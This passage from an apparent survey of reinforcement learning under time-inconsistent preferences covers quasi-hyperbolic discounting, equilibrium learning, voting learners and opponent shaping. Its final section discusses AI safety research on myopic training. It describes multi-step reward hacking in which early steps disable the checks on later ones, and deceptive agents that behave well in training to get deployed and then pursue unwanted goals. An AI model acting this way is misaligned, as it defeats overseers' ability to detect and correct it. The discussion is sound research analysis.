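The same procedure applies to the earlier example of four prizes worth 5, 9, 16 and 31, of which an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t) can take one. The naive agent plans to wait for the 31 but takes the 16 at the third step. After one round, she knows she would do this. At the second step the 16 is worth only 8 to her, so she would now take the 9. At the first step she still expects to end up with the 16, which is worth 5.33, so she waits and gets the 9. After another round she expects the 9, which is worth 4.5 at the first step, so she takes the 5 immediately. Experience has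 reduced her prize from 16 to 9 to 5. Valued from the first step, these prizes are worth 5.33, 4.5 and 5, so she is worse off after the first round of learning and recovers part of the loss after the second.

Hu and Zhou measure how time-inconsistent a preference is by the number of rounds. Their main application uses cumulative prospect theory rather than discounting. In this model of choice under risk, people distort probabilities. A gambler with such preferences may plan to leave if she loses and play on if she wins, then do the opposite. She needs more rounds the more strongly she distorts probabilities.

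These rounds are a form of policy iteration. Each round evaluates the current policy, then improves every decision at once, each by the weights that apply when it is made. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) examines why the usual theory of policy iteration doesn't cover such cases. Ordinary methods calculate the value of one state from the value of the next. In the gym example, if the agent exercises, what follows the purchase is worth −1 at the gym door but 2 from the start. No discount factor turns −1 into 2, so a single stored value can't be correct at both points. An improvement by the later weights may also be a loss by the earlier ones, so a new policy isn't guaranteed to be better than the last.

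For problems with a deadline, Lesmana and Pun propose improving the policy backwards from the last step. They prove that this procedure eventually stops at a subgame perfect policy, which for a single agent means a sophisticated one.

### Learning without a deadline

Without a last step, the correction has nowhere to start. Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024) use a two-state example in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. In state 1, the agent can go, which gives no reward and takes it to state 2, or dawdle, which gives a reward of 2 but takes it to state 2 only half the time. State 2 gives a reward of 17 and sends the agent back to state 1.

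The weights in this example are 1, σγ, σγ², σγ³ and so on, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, and the factor σ, between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of every reward except the immediate one. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, an agent that will always go in future gets 18.9 from going now and 19.0 from dawdling now, so it should dawdle. But if it will always dawdle in future, staying in state 1 is worth less, and going now is slightly better.

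Ordinary policy iteration never settles here. It evaluates "always go" and switches to "always dawdle", then evaluates that and switches back. Only an even mixture of the two is stable, because both actions are then worth exactly 18. This instability depends on σ. "Always go" is stable if σ is above about 0.53, and "always dawdle" is stable if it is below about 0.47. Between those values, an agent that follows one rule whenever it is in state 1 has to randomise to be stable.

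If policy iteration stops, its final policy is sophisticated, because it passes the one-shot deviation test. Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022), in *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, assessed the standard method by this criterion in problems without a deadline and found merits and shortcomings. They then designed a backward form of Q-learning that aims to find the sophisticated policy, and compared it with other methods on two small grids.

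Eshwar and colleagues' own algorithm learns from samples, without a description of the environment. It stores a table W of action values and moves each entry towards the target

r − (1 − σ)γr′ + γW′

where r′ and W′ are the next step's reward and table entry. The middle term corrects a mismatch. The next entry counts r′ in full, since r′ is immediate at that point, but from the present step r′ should have a weight of only σγ. Meanwhile the policy shifts towards whichever actions have the higher entries in W. The policy adjusts quickly and the table slowly. In the two-state example, the table drifts towards the values of "always go" while going looks better and towards those of "always dawdle" while dawdling looks better. Each drift leads back to the border between the two regions, and the table comes to rest at the values of the even mixture.

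The general theorem establishes less than that account of the example. Eshwar and colleagues prove that the table's entries stay bounded, and that if the table and the policy both converge, the limit is an equilibrium with its correct values. They don't prove that the algorithm converges. In their small but encouraging experiment, a shop can stock at most two items and faces random daily demand, and several runs of the algorithm found various equilibria. Which equilibrium a learner reaches can depend on chance or on where it started.

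*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves convergence for a different class of problems. In its model, time is continuous and ends at a fixed date. The agent can steer the average direction of a random process but not its noise level, and it receives a bonus for randomising. Because of the bonus, a small change in the values causes only a small change in the policy instead of a sudden switch.

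Softening the switch in the two-state example shows why that helps. Suppose the agent goes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/λ)), where D is how much better going is than dawdling and λ sets the amount of randomness. With λ = 0.1 and a start at "always go", the probability of going in successive rounds is 1, 0.25, 0.66, 0.40, 0.56 and 0.46, and it converges to 1/2. With λ = 0.05, the swings never die out, so softening the switch doesn't guarantee convergence in this example. Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the example because it has discrete time steps and no final date.

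In an ordinary problem, one can prove convergence by showing that each round brings the values closer to the optimal ones, which are known to exist. Here nobody knew beforehand that an equilibrium existed, so Huang and colleagues instead showed that the difference in values between one round and the next shrinks exponentially, which means the values must approach a limit. They then showed that this limit belongs to an equilibrium. The only earlier convergence result they know of, for an investor who weighs average gains against their variance, requires the first policy to be close to an equilibrium already.

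### Learning to commit

A resolute learner has an easier task. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the weights on rewards fall by the same factor γ at each step, except between the first reward and the second, so the problem after the first step is an ordinary one. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves that the best plan from the start uses one rule for the first step and the ordinary optimal policy for every step after it.

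Eshwar's learning algorithm keeps two tables, Z and Q. Z is updated by ordinary Q-learning. Q moves towards (1 − σ)r + σZ, which gives the immediate reward its full weight and later rewards their reduced weight. The agent uses Q for its first choice and Z from then on. Eshwar gives a theorem that his method for evaluating a fixed policy of this form converges with probability one, and he also reports a convergence guarantee for the learning algorithm. The guarantee for the learning algorithm is unsurprising, since ordinary Q-learning converges under standard conditions and Q only combines its result with the immediate reward.

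The gym example fits this scheme exactly, because its weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are quasi-hyperbolic, with σ = 3/4 and γ = 2/3. Exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4 in table Z, so buying is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1 in table Q, and the agent buys. At the gym door, the agent exercises if it uses Z but goes home if it uses Q again, because exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 in Q. The same two tables therefore produce a resolute agent or a naive one, depending on whether the program switches to Z after the first step. A sophisticated agent can't use these tables, because they contain the values of a plan it wouldn't carry out.

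In the two-state example, the different ways of learning lead to these results for an agent that starts in state 1:

| Learner | What it does in state 1 | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for the first step | Dawdles once, then always goes | 19.0 |
| Policy gradient, one rule per state | Always goes | 18.9 |
| Equilibrium learner | Goes half the time | 18.0 |
| Replans on every visit | Always dawdles | Just under 17 |

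The policy gradient learner in the second row can't tell its first visit to a state from later ones, so it has to treat them alike. Eshwar and colleagues derive its gradient and find that the extra weight on immediate reward counts only in the states where episodes begin, while the ordinary exponential comparison counts in every state the agent visits. Following this gradient therefore doesn't lead to their equilibrium, so their algorithm compares the actions within each state instead.

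The equilibrium learner's result is also worse than "always go" on every visit to state 1. All the agent's later selves would gain if it always went, but each would gain slightly more if it alone did not go.

### Existence and computing cost

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a sophisticated policy exists under broad conditions if the policy may change with time. They cut the problem off at later and later dates, solve each shortened version backwards, and show that some of these solutions approach a policy for the full problem. The proof does not give a method for computing the policy.

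*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for computing the policies of an agent whose discount factor changes over time. At each time the agent is treated as a separate self, which discounts exponentially using the factor for that time. If the factor approaches a limit, and that limit isn't one of finitely many values where two different policies tie, then all selves after some date T agree on one policy. The method computes that policy and then works backwards from T. It has to evaluate the future separately for each earlier self, so its running time grows with the square of T.

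In one of their examples, the first self is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.1, and all later selves have a factor of 0.8. The agent can stay where it is and earn 4, invest for 0 and earn 10 on the way back, or earn 4 by moving to a dead end, where it earns 3 at every step from then on. The impatient self would like to stay forever, for a value of 4.44, but the later selves would invest repeatedly, which averages 5 per step. Since the first self knows this, staying is worth only 4.10 to it, while the dead end is worth 4.33. It takes the dead end, which neither kind of self would choose if it controlled every step. A learner that reached this equilibrium would have converged correctly, but the example gives some support to Lattimore and Hutter's remark that it isn't always clear such a policy should be played.

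Gan and colleagues also show that finding an equilibrium can be very hard. Deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, even if the discount factor stays constant up to a date T and is 0 afterwards. This means that the time any method needs can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. By contrast, computers can find an optimal policy efficiently when the discount factor is constant and there is no deadline.

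The difficulty comes from the distant date. Writing T as a million takes only twenty binary digits, but working backwards takes a million steps, and each further digit doubles the number of steps. Gan and colleagues derive their result from an ordinary problem with a fixed horizon and unchanging preferences, which is already this hard. The hardness disappears if T is small or if the description is as long as the horizon, so it is no obstacle to training on short tasks. One can also settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no self could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its action. Such equilibria exist even when the limit is a borderline value, and the time needed to find one depends mainly on how quickly the discount factor converges.

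### How far ahead a learner has to look

With exponential discounting the optimum is clear, but the foresight needed to learn it can vary. In the original two-step example, an agent that assumes it will toss a coin at the second choice values B at 3.5 and correctly prefers it to A. If the second choice is between 5 and −5, the same agent values B at 1 and wrongly prefers A. To choose B, it has to look one step further and notice that it can pick the 5.

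Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan built a measure of difficulty on this distinction in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent has to search to find the best next action, if it estimates the value of each position where the search stops by playing on at random from there. They collected 155 deterministic problems from common benchmarks and computed exact solutions. Reinforcement learning with neural networks tended to succeed when the best action under random later play was also the best action overall, and tended to fail otherwise.

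A task can therefore be long and still need little foresight. If every sensible step makes later success more likely even for a player who then moves at random, a learner can improve one step at a time. A combination lock is the opposite case. With ten steps, two actions at each and a reward of 10 for the one correct sequence, random play after a correct first action yields an average of 10/512, or about 0.02. An immediate reward of 0.05 looks better. Even without that alternative, the agent would need hundreds of attempts to notice that one first action is better than the other. The measure accounts for this by adding a term for the number of random trials.

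Value iteration starts from arbitrary values, say 0, and repeatedly replaces each Q(s, a) with the reward plus γ times the best value at the next state. After k rounds from 0, each entry is the best discounted return over k steps, starting with action a in state s. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and the best action's value is 0.1 higher than the next best, this bound guarantees the correct choice after about 760 rounds.

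The number of rounds actually needed can be far smaller. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.9. The correct values are 100 and 99.9. After one round the table contains 1 and 0.9, so both entries are wrong by 99, but the better action already has the higher value. Lee (2026) generalises this in *Beyond The Bellman Fixed Point*. An error that is the same for every entry doesn't affect the choice, so the table only has to get close to the correct values plus some constant. Lee proves that value iteration gets close enough in a finite number of rounds, after which its choices are optimal even though its values are still wrong.

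## What learners converge to when other players also choose

A program that learns alone faces a task that stays the same while it learns. In a game or a committee, the value of an action also depends on what the others do next, and they may still be learning. Liekah (2023), in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, describes each agent as pursuing a moving target, and the convergence guarantees for single learners no longer apply.

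Learning is easier when players move one after another, because nothing follows the last move. The last player can learn which option is best while the others are still learning, and that player's choice then determines what the previous move is worth. In the earlier example, Ann gets 2 if she stays at x. If she moves to y, Ben either stops there, which gives her 1, or goes on to z, which gives her 3. While Ben still chooses at random, moving is worth 2 to Ann on average, the same as staying. Once he has learned that he does better at z, moving is worth nearly 3. Ann can learn this from her own results, even if she doesn't know that Ben exists.

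### Convergence to backward induction

Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, proved that this works in general. Their players repeat a finite game in which they move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Each player keeps a number for every move she can make and picks the move with the highest number. Jehiel and Samet call her myopic because she considers only her next move, but her choice isn't myopic in the sense used here, because the numbers come from the payoff at the end of the game and so already include the effects of later moves.

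The simplest way to update the numbers is to replace them with the latest payoff. This is enough in games that a player can only win or lose. If she has a strategy that guarantees a win, and her numbers start at zero or above, then with probability 1 she eventually wins every time, whatever the others do. She may never find the guaranteed strategy, though, because she will keep making a risky move if a careless opponent lets her win with it.

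The method fails when there are more than two payoffs. In one of Jehiel and Samet's examples, a single player can go right and get 2, or go left and then choose between 10 and −10. If she goes left and picks −10, she values "left" at −10 and may never return. Occasional random moves don't solve this. If she picks −10 at random, she avoids the left branch until another random move takes her back. These two random moves are equally rare, so she spends half her time on each branch however seldom she explores.

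Averaging solves this. If the number for each move is its average payoff over all the games in which she made it, a slip one time in ten leaves "left" with an average of 8, well above 2.

Jehiel and Samet's main theorem combines averaging with exploration. Suppose the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, and every player picks the move with the highest average, except with a fixed probability δ of choosing at random. Then there is a threshold δ₀ such that, for any δ between 0 and δ₀, with probability 1, from some time on every player picks the equilibrium move at every node except when exploring.

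The proof follows the order of backward induction. Because exploration never stops, the players reach every node again and again. At the last nodes, each move's average payoff approaches its actual payoff, so the players who move there settle on their best moves. Each move one step earlier then leads to the same continuation nearly every time, so its average approaches the payoff that backward induction assigns to it. The same argument then applies to the step before that, and so on.

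Each player only needs to know which moves are available on her turn and to remember her own moves and payoffs. She doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs, or even how many players there are. Sophisticated voters, by contrast, need to know one another's rankings.

The theorem requires rarer exploration in longer games, which can make learning very slow. In a game of 20 moves with two options at each, players who each explore a tenth of the time follow the equilibrium path to the end in only about 36% of games, so most of the payoffs in the first mover's averages come from games with at least one accidental move. Rarer exploration reduces these accidents but makes some nodes very hard to reach. In a ten-move centipede game where the players have learned to take at once, if each explores a tenth of the time and passes on half of those occasions, they reach the last node about once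 in 500 billion games. The theorem's phrase "with probability 1 there comes a time" sets no limit on how long that takes.

All players must also learn in this way. If only one player learns by averaging and her opponents are arbitrary, Jehiel and Samet prove only that her long-run average payoff will be close to what she could secure if everyone else worked against her. In the three-voter committee, this guarantees her nothing better than the option she likes least, because the other two voters can always impose it.

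Laslier and Walliser (2005), in *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games*, reach a similar result with a rule that needs no separate exploration. A player adds up everything she has earned from each move and chooses each move with probability proportional to its total. In a finite game where players move in turn, with positive payoffs and a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, play converges to that equilibrium with probability 1. Random choices fade out by themselves under this rule, whereas Jehiel and Samet's players keep exploring at a constant rate.

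Worse moves can fade very slowly. Suppose one move has a payoff of 2, another has a payoff of 1, and both totals start at 1. The better move's total grows twice as fast in percentage terms on average, so it grows roughly as the square of the other. Ignoring luck, the player makes the worse move only a tenth of the time after about 50 rounds. If the payoffs are 2 and 1.9, this takes more than 10¹⁸ rounds. Adding the same amount to every payoff also slows this learner down, though it changes neither the players' preferences nor the comparison of averages.

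### The three-voter agenda with learners

In the agenda from the section on voting, the committee first chooses between a and b, and then between the winner and c. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Sincere voting leads to c, and sophisticated voting leads to b. Suppose each voter is now a learner who receives a payoff of 2, 1 or 0 when her first, second or third choice wins, and credits this payoff to both of her votes.

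At first, everyone votes at random. If a survives the first vote, the committee ends up with a or c equally often, so voter 1 gets 1 on average. If b survives, she gets 0.5. She therefore learns to vote for a, which is the sincere vote. The other two also start by learning their sincere votes, and for a while c wins.

Meanwhile, all three voters are learning that it is best to vote sincerely in the second ballot. The more reliably they do so, the less option a is worth to voter 1, because it will lose to option c.

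| Sincere votes in the second ballot | Voter 1's average if a survives | Voter 1's average if b survives | Her better first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | a |
| 76% | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.91 | b |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | b |

Once about 76% of second votes are sincere, b becomes the better first vote for voter 1, and she starts to learn to vote for it. The sincere first vote remains best for voters 2 and 3 throughout. Voter 1 therefore looks myopic early in training and sophisticated later, although she uses the same learning rule throughout and never predicts anyone's vote. Eckel and Holt's human participants changed in a similar way as they gained experience.

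Voter 1 is late to switch from a to b because her averages include old results. Suppose each option has survived 100 times while second votes were random, and everyone then starts voting sincerely in the second ballot. Each option has to survive another 50 times before b's average overtakes a's. If she instead moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, she needs only four more results for each option. If the trainer stops before she switches, she will keep supporting a and would lose to a killer amendment every time.

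Neither theorem strictly covers this committee, because its members vote simultaneously. Having them vote one at a time wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a member who votes last after two others have agreed gets the same payoff either way. The game would still not have a unique equilibrium, even though it has a unique sophisticated outcome. Reasoning backwards from the last ballot still works in this example, provided that every vote is sometimes decisive.

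### Votes that change nothing

A learner learns which vote is better by comparing payoffs. If the other two voters agree, voter 1's payoff is the same whichever way she votes, so she learns nothing from that round about which vote is better.

When the other two voters vote at random, they disagree half the time, and voter 1's vote then decides the result. She averages 0.875 when she votes for a and 0.625 when she votes for b. This gap of 0.25 is half the 0.5 difference in reward between the two results. In a committee of 101 whose other members vote at random, her vote decides about 8% of rounds. If each of the others instead votes for the same side with probability 0.6, it decides about 1%. The number of rounds she needs to detect the gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so she needs more than 2,000 times as many rounds when her vote decides 1% of them as when it decides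 50%.

The signal can also vanish. If all three members vote for a in every ballot that includes it, voter 2 gets 0 whatever she does, so a learner that never explores has no reason to stop voting for a.

Exploration restores the difference in reward between voting for a and voting for c. If each of the other two voters votes at random in a tenth of ballots and otherwise votes for a, voter 2 can expect each to vote for a 95% of the time. In the ballot between a and c, voting for c then gives her an average reward of 0.0975, and voting for a gives her 0.0025. She learns to vote for c, and so does voter 3. Farquharson ruled out the unanimous vote for a by eliminating weakly dominated strategies. Exploration has the same effect here because it produces the rare cases in which such a strategy does worse. If exploration ends too soon, the committee can keep voting unanimously for a.

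A trainer who knows the voting rule can reduce the noise by recounting each ballot with one member's vote reversed and rewarding that member for the difference between the two results. A vote that didn't change the result then earns 0. In an agenda, the trainer would also need to know how the second ballot would have gone if the first had gone the other way, which requires a model of how the members vote.

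### Artificial voters with more than one decision

Testing for foresight across votes requires a task in which an earlier vote affects what a later one can achieve. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built such tasks for a different purpose. They wanted an agent to act sensibly when its designer isn't sure which moral theory is right, so they had a separate neural network vote on the agent's actions on behalf of each theory. Each network's votes count in proportion to the designer's confidence in its theory.

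The decisions are versions of the trolley problem. A trolley will hit X people unless the agent switches it to a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian network gets a score of −X if the agent does nothing and −1 if it switches. The deontological network counts only harm that the agent itself causes, so its scores for the same two choices are 0 and −1. Each network has the same budget of votes and decides how many to cast for or against each action.

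With a single decision to make, the theory with more weight always determined the decision, whether X was 2 or 10. Saving votes had no benefit, so both networks used all of theirs. In the next version, the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one vote budget for both, and didn't learn the second X until the second problem. The first decision now depended partly on X. When few lives were at stake, the networks saved votes for later.

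Saving a vote for a later decision shows foresight, since an unspent vote is useless to a voter who cares only about the present decision. X was equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10. If X is 2 in the first problem, the utilitarian network can gain 1 by winning that problem, but 4.5 on average by winning the second.

The evidence is qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, then mapped its decisions over 300 weights and 300 values of X. Training didn't settle in the two-problem version, so they showed the map they judged closest to an equilibrium. When they repeated a harder problem with three options, training was completely unstable, and they couldn't tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

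The second test of foresight shows how a standard learning method can go wrong. To save X people, the agent must first lie to a guard and then push a large man onto the tracks. The utilitarian theory doesn't penalize the lie, while the deontological theory penalizes it, but far less than the push. Lying and then not pushing is the worst combination, because it breaks a rule and saves nobody.

In this test, each network learns how good every possible action of the agent is for its theory, and a formula converts these values into votes, so the networks don't choose their votes tactically. With Q-learning, the agent often told the lie and then didn't push. Q-learning assumes that the best next action will follow, so the utilitarian network valued the lie as though that network alone would decide on the push. It won the vote on the lie but lost the vote on the push. Ecoffet and Lehman call this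 the illusion of control. With SARSA, which learns from the next action that the vote actually selects, the useless lie almost disappeared.

In the three-voter agenda, the same mistake would keep voter 1 voting sincerely however long she trained. If she uses Q-learning to value the committee's decisions, she values a at 2, because she assumes the committee will pick a over c, and b at 1. Voter 3 expects to get c after either a or b, so she values them equally and her choice between them is arbitrary. The error comes from learning the value of the group's decisions while assuming control over them. A Q-learner that values only its own votes avoids this error, because its estimates for the second ballot already account for the other voters' ability to outvote it.

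SARSA doesn't always settle either. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula weakens a theory's vote on each decision when its values vary more across the decisions the agent meets. They describe a case with two equally weighted theories where taking either first action leads to decisions that weaken the vote for that action, so the agent switches back and forth forever. Only an even mixture of the two actions would be stable, as in the earlier two-state example of going and dawdling.

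### Artificial voters in single and repeated elections

Most other experiments train voters on a single election or on the same election repeated many times. These experiments can show whether learners vote strategically, but not whether they look ahead to a later ballot.

Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning agents for iterative voting*, repeated a plurality election, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. The voters knew only the previous winner and could all change their votes at once. Each voter's reward depended on how highly it ranked the winner. In extensive simulations, the voters learned to make decisions about as good as those of well-known voting procedures, even as the number of voters or candidates grew.

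These voters were multi-armed bandits, so they learned one value for each possible vote, regardless of the situation, and did not plan ahead. A bandit can learn that voting for its second choice works better than voting for its first, but not that a vote now will affect the options in the next round. In this setting the options don't change, so a vote's only lasting effect is on what the other learners do next, which a bandit ignores.

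Liekah extended the design to referendums with several yes-or-no questions, where sincere voting can produce very bad outcomes. In one of her examples, three voters each want two of three proposals to pass, and each wants a different pair. Every proposal gets two of the three votes, so all of them pass, which is the outcome all three voters like least. If the first voter instead submits her second choice, that choice wins. Her score rises from 0 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the group's average also rises from 0 to 6. Liekah reports that her learners, who vote simultaneously and ignore one another, learn to make better collective decisions. This result, too, concerns strategic voting within one ballot.

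What these learners know affects how they vote, as it does for human voters. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied this in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* by controlling what information a strategic voter's neural network received as input. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained all the voters at once, in elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. Each voter could approve any number of candidates, and the voting rules then selected a committee.

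When the voters knew everyone's preferences and could gain by misreporting their own, they consistently learned to do so, often by withholding approval from their favourite candidate. This can help because the rules give less weight to voters who already have a representative on the committee, so approving someone who will win anyway wastes influence. When the voters knew only their own preferences, they settled on approving a certain number of their top candidates. No voter could then expect to gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy, on a scale where the candidates' values add up to 1.

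The voters approved too few candidates, so the stable result wasn't the best one for the group. Requiring them to approve at least 40% as many candidates as seats raised total welfare in about half of 576 test elections and lowered it in 3%. Each election was a single simultaneous vote, so short-sightedness did not cause the lost welfare.

Some larger simulations exclude foresight by design. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) trained up to 1,703 simulated voters to divide tokens among public projects, using data from real elections in Aarau and Toulouse. The voters found compromises by shifting towards cheaper projects. Because each simulation covered one election with fixed projects, the learning rule gave no weight to future rewards. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (Majumdar and Pournaras, 2023) let 50 to 100 voters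 exchange proposals over many rounds until they agreed, but set the discount factor to 0, so each voter considered only the current round's reward.

### Shaping what others learn

Liekah describes independent learners as treating the other agents as part of the environment. They react to what the others do now but ignore how their own behaviour changes what the others will learn. Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for this effect.

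Voter 3 has a reason to use this, because once the committee has learned to vote sophisticatedly, b wins and she gets 0. A sophisticated voter 1 wouldn't believe her promise to support a in the second ballot. But if voter 1 is a learner and a has won the second ballot often enough in the past, her averages will lead her to vote for a, whether or not she believes the promise.

Let x be the probability that voter 3 supports a against c, and y the probability that voter 1 votes for a in the first ballot. All the other votes are sincere, which makes each of these two votes decisive. The expected payoffs are:

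Voter 1: 2xy + (1 − y)

Voter 3: y(2 − x)

If voter 3 is independent, raising x by a small amount reduces her payoff by y times that amount, so she lowers x. Voter 1 gains from raising y only if x is above 1/2. Once x falls below 1/2, y starts to fall too, and the committee ends up with b.

A shaping voter 3 looks at her payoff after voter 1 has learned from the current x. If voter 1 adjusts y by β times the slope of her own payoff, voter 3 expects

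(y + β(2x − 1))(2 − x)

Raising x still lowers the immediate reward, but it also makes voter 1 more likely to vote for *a* next time. When x and y are both 1/2, the second effect is larger if β is above 1/6. If voter 1 learns more slowly than that, voter 3 has to look ahead to many of her updates rather than one.

If voter 3 looks far enough ahead, she keeps x just above 1/2. At x = 0.6, voter 1 learns to vote for a. Voter 1 then gets 1.2 instead of 1, voter 3 gets 1.4 instead of 0, and voter 2 gets 0.4 instead of 2. In the second ballot, voter 3 often votes for a although she prefers c and could get it immediately. She acts like the resolute agent, but here keeping to the plan brings her more reward in later rounds, because the same voters meet again.

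Voter 1 can use the same strategy. If she votes for *b* until voter 3 supports *a* 90% of the time, voter 3 gets 1.1 by complying and 0 by refusing, so he does better to comply. When both voters try to shape each other, the one who adjusts more slowly has the advantage.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues turned the idea of anticipating another player's learning step into a training method. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two learners trained this way came to cooperate by repaying like with like, while independent learners defected. The method has to calculate how the other player's update depends on the learner's own policy, which is difficult with large networks. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque and colleagues, 2025) replaces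 this calculation with a simpler adjustment. Actions that benefit the other player become more likely when the interaction has been going well for the learner, and less likely when it has been going badly. Duque and colleagues report state-of-the-art cooperation and resistance to exploitation in several games of this type. Those games reward reciprocity between players who meet repeatedly, and none is a committee agenda, so the results don't show whether a shaping learner would discover voter 3's strategy by itself.

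## Whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents

Some AI safety researchers would like capable agents that don't plan far ahead, partly because designers rarely manage to write a reward that captures everything they want. An agent can then score well by doing something its designer would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. An overseer has a fair chance of noticing a hack that takes a single action, but each step of a longer hack can look harmless, and an early step may even disable the checks on a later one.

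Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. They define it as a hack in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and none is enough alone. An agent that cares only about immediate reward has no reason to prepare such a hack, whether or not an overseer would catch it.

Another reason is deception. An agent with unwanted goals might behave well during training so that its developers deploy it, then pursue those goals afterwards. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which an agent with no interest in later reward should have no reason to do.

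Both hopes depend on designers being able to produce a myopic agent. Myopic training is the obvious method, but it can still produce a farsighted agent in several ways.

### What "myopic" can mean

Whether training is myopic is easy to check, because the code specifies which rewards count towards each action's score. But most of the safety argument is about the agent that training produces. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and says that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

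One possible definition of a short-sighted agent is an agent that tries to get only the present step's reward, as if its discount factor were 0. This definition concerns the agent's goal, which its behaviour may not reveal.

A stricter definition also requires the agent to ignore the effects of its own output. Suppose a forecaster earns a point for each correct forecast about a bank. If it announces a run on the bank, depositors panic and the forecast comes true 95% of the time. If it announces a calm day, it is right 70% of the time. A forecaster that maximizes only today's score announces the run. It has no long-term plan, but it still causes a bank run in order to improve its score. A forecaster that met the stricter definition would give the forecast it would make if nobody were going to read it.

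Some researchers use "myopic" more broadly, for any agent that changes the relative weights it puts on the same future rewards from one decision to the next. A naive agent that buys a gym membership intending to exercise, but then goes home instead, would count as myopic in that sense even though it plans ahead.

### The button game

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests the idea with a small game. In each episode, an agent can press a button or not. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 in that episode and −10 in the next. The agent's reward in each episode therefore depends on its current choice and on what it, or its predecessor, did in the previous episode.

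| | Presses now | Refrains now |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed last time | −9 | −10 |
| Refrained last time | 1 | 0 |

Pressing earns 1 more than refraining in both rows, so a myopic agent presses every time and gets −9 in every episode after the first. An exponential discounter refrains if its discount factor is above 0.1. The designers in this example want the agent to press, because refraining means giving up present reward for later reward, as a deceptive agent would.

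The main worry in the essay is that an agent might refrain from pressing the button even though it cares only about the present episode. If it knows that its predecessor reasoned the same way, it may conclude that its predecessor almost certainly made the same choice it is about to make. It then compares −9 for pressing with 0 for refraining, and doesn't press. Philosophers call this superrational reasoning.

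Whether the argument is sound depends on what a choice can be evidence for. The agent can't change what its predecessor has already done, so causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends pressing. Other decision theories recommend refraining, because they evaluate the agent's way of choosing, which similar agents share. An agent that is myopic about time could use either kind of theory.

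An agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. In another version of the game, pressing reduces the reward of every agent after episode 1,000 by 10. If an agent gives probability p to being one of those later agents, its expected gain from pressing is 1 − 10p, so it refrains when p is above 0.1. An AI system that can't tell whether it is in training or already deployed is in a similar position.

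Uncertainty about which player's action is which has a comparable effect. Alice and Bob play a game in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Suppose there is an even chance that the game swaps their actions. When one cooperates and the other defects, each player's expected payoff is then the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even though neither cares about the other or about the future.

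In another case, an agent can either press a "stop" button for a reward of 1 or give up 1 so that its predecessor gets 10. A myopic agent should press "stop". But if the predecessor decided whether to create this agent by predicting its choice, the agent may conclude that it exists only because it is the kind of agent that gives up reward for its predecessor.

*Open Problems with Myopia* considers giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that ignores all such considerations. Causal decision theory comes close, but the essay points out that agents using it do worse in many problems of this kind, which could give them a motive to change how they reason.

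Even a dependable decision theory wouldn't be enough, because an agent can be myopic about the wrong goal. An agent whose only aim at each moment is to leave the button alone is perfectly short-sighted and never presses it. Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic doesn't by itself tell us what it will do. According to the essay, training is unlikely to produce such contrived goals. All of its cases are thought experiments, with no examples of trained agents that reason in these ways.

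### Foresight from the training signal, and from elsewhere

A more ordinary source of foresight is the training signal itself. A learner that copies a strong chess player's moves will sacrifice a piece to win one later, even though its training never credits the sacrifice with the later gain. A learner can also acquire foresight from a supervisor who scores each action by where it is likely to lead. Language models trained to predict the next piece of text can likewise write coherent paragraphs. Researchers have observed this kind of foresight, and the experiments below rely on it.

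Such an agent doesn't necessarily plan. But if the scores reflect long-term consequences, working out those consequences is a good way to predict the scores. Myopic training can therefore reward an agent for planning well without ever rewarding it for how a plan turns out.

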